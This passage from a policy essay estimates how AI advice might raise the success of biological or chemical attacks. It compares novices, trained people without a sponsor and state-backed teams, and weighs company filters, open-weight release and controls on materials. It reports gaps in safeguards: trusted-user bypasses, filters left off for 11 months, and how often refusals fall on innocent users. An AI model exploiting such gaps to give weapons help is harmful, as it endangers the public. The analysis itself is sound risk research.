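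The other complication, which makes AI more dangerous, is that its advice might improve other parts of an attack as well as knowledge. For instance, it might let a smaller team do the work, so that fewer people have to keep the secret. If AI raised knowledge to 0.5, organisation to 0.4 and materials to 0.15, the chance of success would be 0.03. That is 15 times the starting figure, even though no single part rose more than fivefold.

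AI may also lead more groups to try. If ten groups each have a 0.002 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.02. If 30 groups each have a 0.01 chance, it is 0.3, or fifteen times as high. People might try because of what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. The newcomers would probably be less capable than those who would have tried without AI, so the average chance of success could fall while the total number of successes rose. More amateurs might also mean more arrests, since people who make mistakes are easier to find.

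### Trained people without a sponsor

The same arithmetic indicates who gains most from better advice. Perfect knowledge raises the chance of success by

(1 − knowledge) × materials × organisation

so the gain is greatest for people who have the other two but still lack some of the knowledge. Three more invented profiles illustrate this:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Materials | Organisation | Chance now | With perfect knowledge | Gain |
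|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 2% | 1.8 points |
| Trained people, no sponsor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| Team with an expert state behind it | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 51.3% | 54% | 2.7 points |

The novices' chance of success rises the most in relative terms, by a factor of ten, but the trained people's chance rises by more than three times as many percentage points. The state's team gains less because it already has the experts. These results depend on the numbers chosen. A badly run state programme like Iraq's, with plenty of equipment and too little expertise, could gain more than anyone in the table, so companies have good reason to keep state programmes in their threat models.

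Biosecurity experts told Transformer that they worried more about skilled people than about beginners, and the history of independent groups supports their view. A threat model based on real cases would start with people like Aum's Seiichi Endo and al-Qaeda's Rauf Ahmed, who had some of the right training and no state help in building a weapon.

The companies' thresholds cover trained specialists only indirectly. Once a model crosses the lower threshold, the filters that Anthropic installs because of novices also apply to virologists. Before that point, a model may be too weak to carry a beginner through the work but good enough to answer a specialist's questions about a neighbouring field, and such a model could pass safety tests designed around novices. This problem is temporary for a company that runs its own model, since the next model will probably cross the threshold, but it may be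 permanent for an open-weight developer because nobody can recall a model after its release.

A second gap is that companies have to exempt some scientists from their filters, or legitimate research suffers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85% because too many of them were harmless. The model still blocks riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology, but Anthropic's rules allow trusted users to bypass the filters. Vetting should exclude most impostors, but a disgruntled researcher with a real job and a clean record would look like any other applicant.

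Anthropic's cases show how hard it is to judge such people from their questions. Its September report on misuse, which also described the Yemen cell, includes five cases of biological work. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* described the users as scientists. Anthropic said they had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", but it could not determine what the work was for.

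These cases are weak evidence that anyone was planning an attack. The scientists may have been doing legitimate research, and some may have worked for governments, in which case they were not independent. The cases are better evidence that trained people want this kind of help and that a company can read their conversations without learning their purpose. A novice's purpose is easier to infer, because someone with no scientific job has far fewer innocent reasons than a virologist to ask for help with a dangerous pathogen.

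### How rare the motive is

The main reply to this argument is that hardly anyone with the training wants to use it for mass murder. The 2001 anthrax letters stand out because so few trained biologists have done anything similar. If almost no trained people attempt an attack, doubling their chance of success adds very little harm.

In the table, trained people gain about 3.3 times as many percentage points as novices, so AI would add more successes among novices if they made more than 3.3 times as many attempts. Far more people have a basic science degree than a relevant doctorate, but it is unknown how many of them would persist through months of failure. A successful expert might also do more damage than a successful novice, so AI could add more harm through experts even if it added more successes among novices.

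Even rare attacks matter if a single success could kill a very large number of people. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a dangerous virus by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan. It estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on rare disasters that nobody has observed.

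GovAI's estimate is hard to test against experience. The chance of a decade without an attack would be 90% if the annual probability were 1.0% and 98.5% if it were 0.15%, so ten years without one would be weak evidence for either figure. The estimate also assumes a ten-point increase in ability. The Active Site trial found no such increase in the share of novices who finished all its core tasks. A newer model might produce one, but the estimate only describes what would follow if it did.

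Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, distrust this sort of calculation. They think discussion of unconventional weapons has become "so fantastical as to be unserious". Hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. They complain that people from other fields took over the debate after September 2001, as the government ended the committees and reports that had connected technical experts with policymakers. They want policy to draw more on data about current trends.

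History supports their warning, since speculation about Iraq and al-Qaeda helped to start a war. Attention and money are also limited, so a government that assigns its few remaining specialists to imagined attackers may be unprepared for a state that uses chemical weapons now. Their examples all concern states, which fits the record, since states still have most of the skill and nearly all of the material.

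But current trends are a poor guide to a danger that depends on new technology. Data from 2015 would not have predicted that one activist could attack 42 organisations in a month, as a hacker using Claude has since done. Arnold and Mauroni's objection is strongest against threat models in which a lone beginner does everything with a chatbot, because there is no record of anyone coming close. It is weaker against threat models of trained people without a sponsor, because Aum and al-Qaeda employed such people, and AI would change one part of a threat that already exists.

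Breaking Defense (2026) published a different challenge, arguing that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as unconventional ones and hire terrorism experts. The cases of the Yemen cell and Boko Haram support this argument, since both groups used AI for conventional weapons, which the chemical and biological thresholds do not cover. A company that looks only for attackers like Endo could miss an engineer testing a rocket.

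### A company's refusals and a sponsor's restraint

Unlike a state sponsor, an AI company has no reason to fear being bombed after an attack, but it can lose customers, face lawsuits or attract harsh new laws. Breaking Defense warns the industry that a major AI-assisted attack could bring mandatory data collection and limits on distributing models. This pressure is weaker than the threat of bombing, and it might not fall only on the company whose model helped the attackers. If regulators restricted every developer after an attack, careful companies would bear much of the burden for a careless one's failure.

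State sponsors also know far more about the people they help than AI companies do. Iran has dealt with Hizballah for decades and chooses what to send, while an AI company serves millions of strangers through a text box. If 100 of 100 million users wanted help with mass murder, a filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand flagged users would be dangerous. Attacks are uncommon because so few people want to commit them, but this also means that refusals fall mostly on innocent users, and a company under pressure from paying scientists will be tempted to relax them.

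A company can be more consistent than a sponsor because it can apply the same rule to every user at once and has no strategic reason to want any of them armed. Iran relaxed its limits on missiles when that suited its war. A company might relax its own limits for commercial reasons, or fail to apply them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological filters were off for about 11 months on those exchanges. The lapse probably mattered less than the number makes it seem, since contractors are a far smaller and better-known group than the public, but it shows that having a written policy doesn't guarantee that the filter is working.

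Neither kind of restraint applies to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) surveyed Europe, the United States, China and Britain and found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe enough to release. It proposes tiered release, with more openness for models that pass a rigorous risk assessment.

The developer's decision to release is therefore the last point at which anyone can impose restraint. Tests cannot fully settle that decision. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme. A developer making an irreversible choice under such uncertainty has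 more reason than Anthropic to describe possible attackers carefully, because it will have no accounts to ban if the description was wrong.

Refusals by closed models achieve less when open models are close behind. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. The gap can be much smaller on particular skills. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. On these estimates, a refusal often delays a determined group by months. That gives governments and suppliers time to prepare, but a state sponsor could withhold its weapons specialists indefinitely.

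The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, makes nine predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack, worded so that events could prove them wrong. It defines a major event by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. Its authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members.

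Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects harm on this scale to come through biology, chemistry or computer networks, the fields that companies and government institutes mainly watch (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). Casper also expects that the attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

The first expectation conflicts with Breaking Defense's emphasis on conventional attacks. A large conventional bombing planned with AI could easily cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and armed groups already have explosives and regularly use them. Such an attack might well come first, but it would not count against the nine predictions because it falls outside their subject.

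The second expectation is broad, because it rules out only closed models with good safeguards. It could also become hard to test, since people will be inclined to call a model's safeguards poor after an attack has succeeded. A company could reduce that problem by publishing beforehand how well its safeguards withstand determined testers. If the expectation is right, the available model with the weakest safeguards matters more than the average one, because a group turned away by several careful companies could still use a careless company's model or download one.

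### Why controls on materials still matter

Controls on materials work whichever AI model a group uses, and they don't depend on reading chats or judging why someone asked a question. Governments require export licences for some equipment, suppliers check who their customers are, and laboratories and nuclear sites keep inventories.

Such controls also become more valuable as knowledge spreads. In the first invented example, halving the chance of getting materials, from 0.1 to 0.05, cuts the chance of success from 0.002 to 0.001. If AI gives the group perfect knowledge, the same control cuts it from 0.02 to 0.01, which prevents ten times as many successes. The control prevents more because a chatbot has helped groups that would otherwise have failed for lack of knowledge to reach the point where they need materials.

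A purchase also leaves evidence, unlike a private conversation with a downloaded model. A supplier who receives an unusual order can ask questions, refuse it or call the police. The supplier gets a better picture of the group's real capability than an AI company does, because people ask chatbots about many things they never attempt.

Biological equipment and industrial chemicals are harder to control than nuclear material, because strict limits would burden hospitals, farms and factories, and checking every small order would still miss some purchases. The UN Security Council's effort to restrict the Houthis' supply of civilian parts faces the same difficulty. A group that holds territory, as the Islamic State did, can also take what it needs.

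Trained people without a sponsor are the hardest to stop through supplier checks, because some of them handle dangerous materials at work and their orders would look normal. Their employers are better placed to notice something wrong, by tracking what people take from the freezer and asking why someone keeps working alone at night.
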